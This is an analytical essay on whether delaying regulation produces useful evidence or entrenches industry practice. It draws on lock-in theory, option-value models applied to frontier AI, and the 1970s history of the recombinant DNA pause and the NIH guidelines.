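# Whether delaying regulation produces useful evidence or locks in industry practice

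## The two claims about waiting, and how to test them on history

Regulatory delay means postponing binding rules, or leaving existing rules unenforced, while a technology spreads. Governments have delayed regulating financial derivatives, parts of biotechnology and much of the internet, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they never made a decision. They face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Defenders of delay hold that evidence accumulates over time, so rules written later will be better. Critics hold that by the time the evidence arrives, firms, investors and users depend on existing practice so heavily that changing it would be too disruptive. Both claims concern what happens during the delay, so past delays can provide evidence for or against them.

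### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting has four premises: the harms of a new technology are uncertain, time reduces the uncertainty, regulators will see what people learn, and they will still be able to act once they have seen it. When all four hold, a regulator gains by waiting. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, which is the benefit of keeping a hard-to-reverse decision open until one knows more.

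Past forecasts support the opening premise well. Chesterman recounts in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission examined the dangers of the motor car in 1906 and considered the main one to be the dust that cars threw up. A strict law based on that finding might have improved Britain's road surfaces, but it would have done nothing about exhaust.

The Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book by Adam Thierer, turns the argument into a general policy that innovation should go ahead unless someone can make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that any problems that develop "can be addressed later". The quoted claim is the argument's fourth premise, and the policy works only to the extent that the premise is true.

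Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for restraint on other grounds. Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a good technology statute would need, and that the largest firms will shape whatever statute they write. Dickinson also points out that tort, contract and criminal law already apply to new inventions. This last point supports waiting, because existing law still applies in the meantime. The rest of the argument does not, or at least not in the same way, because more time will not help lawmakers if they can never learn enough. Dickinson accordingly concludes that new technology laws should be rare, not that they should come once the evidence is in.

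Waiting also doesn't always produce the right kind of evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned a conference when leaded petrol was new that the poisoning would come on too gradually for people to notice. A slow harm with many possible causes can spread for decades without producing the event that would settle the question.

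### The argument from lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a practice persists even though the evidence favours changing it, because change has become too costly or because someone can block it. The argument that delay leads to lock-in also has four premises. The first is that the cost of changing a practice rises as people come to depend on it. The second is that convincing evidence of harm tends to arrive after much of that rise. The third is that those who would bear the cost of change can obstruct it. The fourth is that an earlier rule, written with less knowledge, would have done more good than harm.

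Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains how American administrative law can produce the first three. An agency that wants to issue a rule must publish a proposal, answer the comments, weigh costs against benefits and defend the result in court. With a new technology it lacks the facts to do any of this well, so it waits. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and organises, and its customers form habits. By the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry has the political strength to defeat it. Wansley's main examples are hydraulic fracturing and e-cigarettes, neither of which had a powerful coalition behind it at the start. Public hostility to a technology can also prevent good regulation. One well-publicised crash, for example, could turn the public against self-driving cars and make a sensible rule politically impossible.

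Wansley addresses the fourth premise, which critics of delay often pass over, by proposing that agencies impose temporary moratoria while they run controlled experiments with the technology, so that the early rule produces the missing evidence. Wansley concedes that such experiments may be impossible or unethical where the risk is catastrophic, and too slow where the harm takes decades to appear. Wansley also grants that nobody can prove the general claim in the abstract, so the only evidence for it comes from cases.

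A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a better record than the lock-in argument predicts. Advocates of pollution control often lost at first but won later, because growth in the number of cars and factories made the damage harder to dismiss while engineers showed that the remedies were affordable. Growth therefore strengthened the case for control as well as the opposition to it. According to the article, this works only if the environment can survive the delay without collapse or irreversible loss. Most of the successes also involved familiar mechanisms of harm, such as known pollutants from new machines. Regulators did worse where the mechanism was new, where the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability.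 Internet platforms and general-purpose AI look much more like these harder cases.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge combined both arguments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, he wrote, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but their effect on the air was impossible to foresee. Today everyone can see the effect, but changing the design and use of cars is hard. Collingridge thus accepts the first premise of the argument for waiting and rejects the fourth.

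Collingridge thought that attempts to predict the social effects of a new technology were bound to fail, so he looked for ways to keep technologies correctable at the later stage. He called a decision "corrigible" if a mistake would be quick and cheap to discover, do little damage while it lasted, and be quick and cheap to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the practical implications: keep several technical options alive, prefer those with low fixed costs, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and go on monitoring a technology long after its adoption. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justice, that writers on responsible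 innovation constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the arguments around it.

If Collingridge is right, how long a regulator waits matters less than how much harder the technology becomes to correct in the meantime. A regulator that is not ready to limit a technology might then still do something to keep it correctable.

Keeping a technology correctable requires sacrifices, however, as Collingridge himself said, and Croy objects that he left no way to judge whether they are worthwhile. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or how bad the pollution would be. Without some forecast of how serious the mistakes will be, a developer cannot know how much flexibility to build in. Croy thinks that knowledge comes by degrees, that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and certainty, and that some of the options under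 development, though not all, should be easy to reverse. That seems right, and it means the dilemma depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast change becomes expensive. An inflexible technology can still be safe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest case of the dilemma, has proved far less deadly than its critics in the 1970s feared, largely because its designers and operators built layers of precaution into equipment, procedures and training.

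### Path dependence and three channels of lock-in

The cost of change rises because of path dependence, which means that earlier choices narrow later ones or make them more expensive. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the usual example. George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Wheels must fit the track, so a railway that replaces either one keeps the old size, and each new line benefits from matching its neighbours. Spain kept a different gauge, which hampers rail traffic with the rest of Europe, but converting would cost an estimated $5 billion, and that has ruled out a change.

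The gauge is a case of technical lock-in, which works through designs, standards and equipment that other things now depend on. Legal reliance is lock-in through contracts and investments that people made on the assumption that the law would not change. Political entrenchment is lock-in through the money, votes and lobbying of those who gain from the existing practice, and it is the kind Wansley mainly has in mind. Foxon (2002), in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, draws a similar line between technological and institutional lock-in. The distinction matters because the three kinds need different remedies and evidence of one is not evidence of another. For example, a web company may be able to rewrite its code in a month and still have enough political influence to defeat a bill requiring the change.

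Britain's coal wagons are an example of the legal channel. Nineteenth-century regulation protected collieries that owned wagons by requiring railways to carry the wagons at set rates or pay compensation. By the early twentieth century the wagons were small, decrepit and badly braked. Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Scott that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Scott found few coal users who benefited from the small wagons, contrary to an earlier study's argument that the wagons were convenient for them. The old wagons ran until the state nationalised the coal and rail industries after the Second World War.

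Lock-in and learning can also have the same source. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, describe a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology reduces uncertainty about its merits and also adds experience that raises the payoff from choosing it again. If regulation works at all like this, both claims about waiting can be true at once, because the number of users grows while a regulator waits for them to reveal a harm.

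Liebowitz and Margolis are themselves the leading sceptics about lock-in. They argue that an early choice that persists may be harmless. It may also turn out badly even though everyone chose sensibly given what they knew, which is regrettable but not inefficient. Keeping it is the right decision if switching would cost more than it gained. They count it as a real failure only if people knew of a better, feasible alternative, at the time or since, and did not take it. They find very few convincing examples. Their best-known target is the claim that typists are stuck with an inferior QWERTY keyboard, which they showed rests on dubious experiments.

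Anyone who blames delay for a bad outcome has to answer this objection, since regret about a practice now does not prove that the regulator should have acted sooner. But the objection is weaker in politics than in markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative finding to private markets and added that outside them "less is known". In the wagon case, the cost of change was high partly because of the law, and a remedy followed once the law changed. Puffert notes, though, that nobody has worked out whether changing the law earlier would have been worthwhile. Margolis and Liebowitz's second category is also hard to apply to regulators, because an official who cannot foresee the harm may still foresee that the practice will become harder to change, and can weigh that at the start.

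### Early rules can become fixed too

The wagon owners' rights were themselves an early rule that was sensible when new but became ruinous. Dickinson argues more generally that premature regulation can freeze early designs, discourage experiment and protect incumbents that can afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Agencies then fail to update their rules because rulemaking has become so slow and so open to legal challenge that they avoid it, a problem lawyers call ossification.

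Wansley starts from the same burdensome procedure and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that agencies will miss their chance to act. Both cite the same 1992 article by Thomas McGarity. If they are right about the procedure, a mistaken decision to wait will last, as will a mistaken rule, so waiting is not simply the flexible option. An information duty makes firms test, record, report or disclose without limiting what they may do. It should lock in less than a substantive rule, which limits or conditions what firms may build, sell or do.

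### Three kinds of delay

Delay takes different legal forms. In the simplest, no rule exists because the legislature or agency has not acted, as with fracking and e-cigarettes in Wansley's account. General law still applies, and an injured person can sue, but a regulator that wants to act must build its case from scratch.

In an explicit exemption, a legislature or agency declares that some product or class of firms falls outside a rule that would or might otherwise cover it. It may add preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides state or local laws, and so prevent those governments from trying rules of their own. Legal reliance should build fastest under explicit exemptions, because ending one later takes something away from people who can say they were promised it.

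Non-enforcement leaves the rule on the books. The agency may lack the staff to apply it, or may exercise enforcement discretion, an announced choice not to enforce a rule that it could enforce. In principle this is the easiest kind of delay to end, since the agency needs no new law. But firms that have gone unpunished for years will plan on going unpunished, and if the agency changes its mind, it faces an industry that developed while the rule went unenforced.

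### Four questions for every case

Four questions put the premises of both arguments to a historical case.

1. What evidence did the wait produce, and who could see it? Only public evidence, which regulators and independent researchers can see, does the work that the argument for waiting needs. Knowledge inside a firm does not count until it gets out. Publication alone may not be enough, either: Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of one dominant scientist, Kehoe, led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure to lead in the 1930s.

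2. What had become hard to change by then, and through which channel? The answer should name the equipment, the contracts or the lobby. Size alone is poor evidence of lock-in, since pollution regulators often gained ground as the industries they faced grew larger.

3. Did the evidence alter the rules? Sometimes a rule changes after a scandal or a crash and the accumulated research has little to do with it. The timing and content of the new rule, and the reasons officials gave for it, help to tell these apart.

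4. What would probably have happened otherwise? David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, proposes a workable standard for claims of path dependence. One must show that several paths were open at the time and that each would have held once taken, and also that whoever settled the matter gave little weight to the consequences that now concern us. David objects to placing the whole burden of proof on those who allege a costly mistake, and the point applies to delay as well: to say that an earlier rule would have done harm is also to say what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence on either side is a rule that someone drafted and then dropped, or a comparable country that acted sooner.

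## When waiting is worth its cost: the economic models

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the option value of waiting, under the name quasi-option value. It considered a natural area that people could develop now or later but could never restore, and whose value if left alone would become clearer with time. A planner who relies on today's best estimate and ignores the better information to come will be too quick to develop. Quasi-option value is the value this planner leaves out. The OECD notes that it applies only when uncertainty and irreversibility come with a prospect of learning more, and that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for example when money is spent on equipment with only one use.

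Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reduce the argument to two periods. Development brings a known benefit today and either a gain or a loss in the second period. A planner who builds now accepts either outcome, while one who waits to learn which it will be builds only if it is a gain. Waiting therefore gives up today's benefit to avoid the expected later loss, and the planner should compare those two amounts. The possible later gain doesn't affect the comparison, because the planner can collect it either way. Today's benefit may well be larger, in which case the planner should build at once, even though the development can't be undone.

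This reasoning holds when getting the information does not depend on development, as when botanists study the plants of a threatened forest. It fails when people can get the information only through development, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development now. Fisher and Hanemann thought the botanists' situation was often the more relevant one. Economists who write about AI disagree over which situation applies, which explains much of the difference between their conclusions.

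### A regulator's choice over two periods

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the only irreversible mistake the planner could make was to develop. A regulator deciding when to issue a rule can make two, because it may be unable to repeal a rule it issues early or to pass one it postpones. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two risks trade off.

Suppose a new technology is harmful with probability 0.5. If harmful, it does damage of 10 in period one and 90 in period two, once the technology has spread. A rule prevents the damage at a cost of 10 in period one and 30 in period two. Let q be the chance that regulators learn during period one whether the technology is harmful, e the chance that nobody can pass a rule after period one, and r the chance that nobody can repeal a rule passed in period one.

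A regulator who waits expects to lose 5 in the first period, half of 10. With probability e the rule is then out of reach, and the second period costs another 45 on average. Otherwise the regulator imposes the rule if the technology has proved harmful and drops the idea if it has proved harmless. A regulator still in doubt also imposes it, since 30 is less than 45. Those choices bring the total to 35 − 15q, so that:

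Expected loss from waiting = 50e + (1 − e)(35 − 15q)

A regulator who acts first pays 10 and then 30, but saves the 30 if the technology proves harmless and repeal is possible:

Expected loss from acting first = 40 − 15q(1 − r)

With q at 0.5 and neither kind of obstruction (e = r = 0), waiting has a lower expected loss than acting first, 27.5 against 32.5. If early rules stay repealable (r = 0), acting first is better once e exceeds about 0.22. If nobody can ever repeal an early rule (r = 1), that threshold rises to about 0.56.

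Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the advantage of waiting comes from:

Advantage of waiting = 5 + 15qr − 15e(1 + q)

The 5 is what waiting saves in period one, when the rule costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of only 5, so it is unrelated to learning. The option value of waiting is the middle term, 15qr. It vanishes when early rules are repealable, since a regulator who acted first can use new evidence just as well by repealing. The case for waiting for evidence therefore depends on early rules tending to stick. The last term is the expected loss from losing the power to act. It grows with q because a regulator who can't act can't use good evidence. A higher q thus strengthens the case for waiting only when r is greater than e, that is, when an early rule is more likely to get stuck than a late one is to get blocked.

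Both formulas assume that the truth comes out equally fast with or without the rule. If the rule stops the use that would have revealed the truth, acting first costs 40 even if repeal is easy, the same as for a rule that nobody can repeal, and the threshold for e is again 0.56.

Now suppose that e is 0.3. The loss from waiting is then 34.25, slightly more than the loss from acting first with a repealable rule. An information duty that costs 2, raises q to 0.9 and cuts e to 0.1 lowers the loss from waiting to 26.35, including the duty's cost. Combining the duty with an early substantive rule would give a loss of 28.5, so waiting is again better. Either effect alone would justify the duty. The higher q would lower the loss to 32.05, and the lower e would lower it to 31.75. The fall in e is more speculative, because it depends on a regulator being harder to stop once it has records and trained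 staff.

### How fast a technology should spread

The formal models of AI regulation mostly concern the pace of the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

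The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and to speed up as confidence grows. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an average of 20 years until it strikes, and a 50 percent chance that a sector gets stuck. Twenty years without a disaster lower the probability to about 8 percent, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging and a short delay less important relative to the large gains still to come.

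That surprising result depends on the damage exceeding the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it can reverse when some sectors would still gain on balance after a disaster. They also assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption about learning and reaches a different conclusion. In the model, harms show up only through use, and wider use makes them more likely to appear. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. A society that could learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below one third. If full use reveals whether AI is harmful and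 society can reverse course, it should adopt at any probability up to about 0.49. Between one third and 0.49, it accepts an expected loss in the first period in return for the information.

This conclusion is weaker when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects AI to be beneficial should then adopt it more slowly and look for harm before committing fully. A moderately pessimistic planner, who would otherwise not adopt AI at all, should allow some use, because finding no harm could justify more. If evidence comes from laboratories rather than from use, the prospect of learning is never a reason to adopt faster, and it is a reason for an optimistic planner to adopt more slowly when adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks that laboratories can find direct effects but may miss how people adjust. For instance, a new social media algorithm can look harmless in the short term but change behaviour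 widely once deployed. That seems a fair reason to doubt that testing can replace all experience of use, though it applies less to harms that a tester can look for directly, such as help with building a weapon.

Both of these models have a single planner with one set of beliefs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer who is more optimistic than the public about harm to third parties and whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe. The standard economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the damage it does to others. A tax on actual damage fails here because an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would feign pessimism to pay less.

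Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct regulation does better. The regulator either approves a system at once or restricts it to a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. This resembles the regulatory sandboxes, or supervised small-scale trials, that financial regulators already run. It achieves the best possible outcome in their model, but that result depends on the assumption that withdrawal is always possible and that a withdrawn system does no further harm, which is equivalent to setting e to zero in the earlier example.

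*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the two ways of learning about a technology together, scaling it up and letting time pass at a given scale. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting postpones the gains. The firm in charge knows at least as much as the regulator but is too eager to scale up, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

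They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap along the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. A firm that always scales up to the cap follows that path exactly. A firm that stays below it presumably knows something discouraging, or sees value in holding back until more is known. Since the firm is keener to scale than society is, any slowdown that benefits the firm also benefits society, so the firm's private knowledge can only improve on the regulator's plan. No other policy guarantees a better worst-case outcome across everything the firm might know and however eager it might be to scale.

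Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace, so the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance. The model does not account for the possibility that a regulator wants to keep the cap but loses the authority to do so. The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the firm, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely and how large the technology's harm is to set the cap's path. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify the level of the cap, and they judge with hindsight that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature.

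A technology may also become safe while society waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to this case and find that speed limits remain the best policy. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the main unknown is how productive safety research is. Its model has safety research and the development of stronger AI draw on the same computing power, so the value of slowing down depends on how much the diverted computing power improves safety.

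### Delaying a technology and delaying a rule

All of these models are about how quickly people should build or adopt a technology. The public dispute is mostly about whether legislatures and agencies should hold back binding rules, which is close to the opposite question. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting means keeping the new technology out of the riskier sectors. Firms left to themselves adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage, so a government has to regulate early, through taxes or a temporary ban, to make them wait.

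People confuse the argument for delaying regulation with the argument for delaying the technology because both warn against taking an irreversible step in ignorance, and speakers seldom say which step they mean. Arrow and Fisher meant developing a natural area. Someone who cites option value against an early AI rule is treating the rule as the irreversible step. That can be legitimate, since rules are sometimes hard to reverse, but it requires evidence that this one would be. Uncertainty about the technology is not enough, because it is also a reason to delay the technology.

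Gans's result supports letting people use AI in order to discover its harms. It counts against a rule that would prevent that use, but not against one that requires firms to record what happens. Gans also recommends preparing in advance, for example with institutions that let policymakers respond faster when a harm appears. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption can even become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse, a possibility their model leaves out.

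*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) models the regulator's decision more directly, by comparing the loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the innovation if the loss from wrongly blocking it is relatively small, and allow it if that loss is relatively very large. In the range between, the best policy is to "wait-and-monitor". If the available science cannot distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, this range disappears, and the regulator should risk the smaller loss. Waiting is therefore defensible only alongside monitoring that the regulator can learn from. A sandbox helps by limiting the scale of the trial, which keeps the two losses close enough for monitoring to make sense.

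### Whether the regulator can still act

In the two-period example, e and r are given. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, explain where such numbers might come from. They argue that a policy persists because of investment made once it is in place. They object to the usual account, in which a policy creates an interest group that then defends it, because a group able to keep a subsidy by lobbying should have been able to obtain it that way in the first place, unless something changed after the policy was introduced.

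Suppose a firm earns 100 in its present line of business and could earn 120 in another line that a policy favours, but switching costs 15. Before the firm switches, the policy is worth 5 to it. Once it has switched, losing the policy would mean paying another 15 to go back to earning 100, so the policy is worth 35. The firm can therefore afford to spend seven times as much on lobbying for it. The politician also has less reason to resist, because abolishing the policy would now impose the cost of switching back. Coate and Morris prove that, under certain conditions, the policy is in force in the second period of their model if and only if it was in force in the first.

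Their examples are subsidies and tariffs, but firms can also invest around the absence of a rule. A company that designs its products on the assumption that it may collect data freely has more to lose from a later privacy law, which raises e. An early rule can likewise raise r, for instance when firms that have paid to comply come to value the barrier it creates for newcomers. Coate and Morris add that politicians may refuse a temporary policy that would benefit everyone, because they expect it to become permanent.

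If the mechanism is right, policies should be more persistent where firms have sunk more money into them, and historians can look for this pattern. Coate and Morris assume that only the firm lobbies, on the grounds that each citizen loses too little to organise. The result would fail if citizens did organise.

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, applies to AI Wansley's worry about industries that outgrow their regulators. Callander agrees with Gans that regulators learn mainly from use, so the growth that produces evidence also gives the industry political power to resist regulation. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

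If Callander is right, q and e rise together. Suppose that, in the two-period example, rapid growth raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 and e from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 29.75 to 32.9, even though the regulator is far better informed. Callander also expects the technology itself to become locked in. Early firms can lobby for standards that suit their own approach, so later firms have reason to copy that approach, and others go unexplored.

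Callander suggests two remedies. Legislators could assign authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong, accepting some risk that the industry captures the agency. They could also separate the parts of the industry that have the money from those that have the jobs and the public's sympathy, so that no group has everything it needs to win. The chapter presents this argument without equations or estimates. Growth also does not always favour the industry. In the pollution cases described earlier, growth made the damage harder to dismiss, and e may have fallen.

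### What past cases can measure

The easiest quantity in the example to estimate is probably r. Researchers can list early rules and see which ones governments later relaxed or repealed. They can make a cleaner comparison using close referendums, by counting how many of the policies that barely passed and how many of those that barely failed are in force decades later.

Estimating e is harder. When a legislature declines to act after the evidence arrives, opponents may have blocked the rule, or legislators may have looked at the evidence and found the rule unnecessary. A case counts towards e only if there are signs that officials wanted the rule and that someone stopped it. Checking only whether a rule exists can also make the estimate too low, because a rule that passes after ten years of obstruction looks like a success.

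The historical record helps estimate q because it shows how long convincing evidence took to appear and whether anyone outside the firms could see it. But most of these histories are about technologies that turned out badly, so the sample is skewed. A period without reported harm may also mean that the harm was slow to appear or that nobody was looking, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that each such year is reassuring can mislead. The costs of regulation are only partly recorded, because firms track what they spend on compliance but nobody tracks the products that a rule discouraged.

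Past cases cannot supply the probability that a new kind of technology is harmful, or the size of a harm that has never occurred, and these numbers can outweigh all the others. If the probability of harm in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected loss from never regulating is 10. The early rule costs that much in its first period alone, so waiting is better even if e is 1. If the harm in period two is also ten times larger, acting first is better again once e exceeds about 0.12, with repealable rules and q at 0.5. Two people could therefore agree on all the historical evidence about regulation and still disagree about when to regulate. Acemoglu and Lensman based their starting probability on a survey of AI experts about existential risk, doubling the median answer of roughly 10 percent to allow for lesser disasters, so their 40-year and 60-year timetables depend partly on that survey.

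## Recombinant DNA and engineered crops: strict rules first

In the 1970s American scientists accepted limits on recombinant DNA, a promising new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, before anyone had shown that it did harm. A researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), splices in a gene from another species and returns the loop to a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Scientists paused some of these experiments in 1974, worked under strict rules from 1976 and were free of most of those rules by 1982. Europe also regulated genetically engineered crops early, in 1990, but most of its rules still apply. Comparing the two histories helps show what determines how easy or hard an early rule is to relax, the quantity r in the two-period example.

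### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Worry about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He intended to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg postponed the last step after consulting colleagues. By 1973 researchers had an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from very different sources. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the danger.

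Berg led the Academy's study. In July 1974 he, Baltimore and the rest of his committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the splicing of plasmids, so the request came from people whose own research was at stake.

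The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the work. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement, and the next morning a large majority agreed that most work could go ahead with suitable containment in every experiment. Fredrickson puts the votes against the statement at four or five. One came from James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 request but now wanted to end the pause without broad restrictions.

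### Rules based on presumed risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes their two scales of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment ran from P1, equivalent to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on organisms that would not survive an escape. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send NIH data on how well it survived.

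Each kind of experiment needed a minimum level on both scales. NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment, along with any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment.

The levels reflected presumed risk because nobody had measured the actual risk. At Asilomar, for instance, one working group put all experiments with random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class. It was especially concerned about mammalian DNA, which seemed more likely to carry something that could infect humans. Researchers whose work fell in that class had to look for high-containment laboratories, which were scarce.

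### Evidence produced on purpose

A regulator that stops experiments because it doesn't know their risks may never learn whether it was right. Fredrickson describes this problem at Asilomar, where the experiments that looked most hazardous were also the ones needed to assess the risks. The NIH guidelines largely avoided this problem by allowing most experiments under containment, so the early rules slowed learning without stopping it.

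Much of the evidence concerned K-12, and some of it was already available at Asilomar, where two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such findings. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions. He then built a weakened version of K-12 for use under the guidelines, and what he learned about the strain in the process led him to conclude by 1977 that it posed little danger. In June of that year, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could make K-12 cause disease. Talbot reports their consensus that the strain was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

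Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, also directly tested one of the fears of 1974, that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could spread the virus. They chose polyoma, which can cause tumours in mice. A minute dose infects a mouse, and infected mice make antibodies that are easy to detect, so even a rare infection should have shown up. Working under P4 containment, their team inserted the complete polyoma genome into plasmids, put the plasmids into a weakened strain of K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection.

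None of the mice that received these bacteria became infected. The viral DNA was still intact, since it could infect mice after the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. The team also used a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry the viral DNA. Phages with one copy of the polyoma genome caused no infection, but phages with two copies joined end to end infected some mice when injected, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

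The team took the results as evidence that viral DNA was much less dangerous inside bacteria than in the virus. Critics replied that the double copies had given polyoma a new way to infect an animal. Both readings fit the data. The experiments made it very unlikely that escaped bacteria would start an epidemic of tumour viruses. But they tested only one virus in one bacterial species, and they had no bearing on other dangers, such as bacteria that produce a toxin.

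The polyoma papers appeared early in 1979, a few weeks after NIH first relaxed its guidelines, so their publication cannot explain that decision. The Falmouth meeting and similar meetings on viruses and plant diseases came earlier and probably mattered more. NIH did not publish its formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979. Talbot says that experiments NIH supported provided part of the scientific case for the changes over time.

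In *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright doubts that policy simply followed the science. Wright thinks that considerable uncertainty remained when NIH lifted the controls, and that by then officials had become more interested in the commercial promise of biotechnology. Wright's scepticism is a useful check on the accounts by Fredrickson and Talbot, who both helped to run the system they describe.

### How NIH loosened the rules

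Johnson's 1982 briefing for the US Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, gives the sequence of changes, and Talbot adds some details.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH lowered containment levels for most experiments, exempted the classes with the lowest potential hazard and added a procedure for further amendments. |
| January 1980 | NIH lowered containment for many K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH. |
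| November 1980 | NIH lowered containment for further host organisms and simplified notification again. |
| July 1981 | NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. |
| April 1982 | NIH reorganised the guidelines but kept them compulsory for institutions it funded. |

Johnson notes that about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain. The July 1981 exemption therefore freed roughly that share of the research, five years after the original guidelines, assuming that the mix of experiments stayed the same and that the exemption covered nearly all work with the strain.

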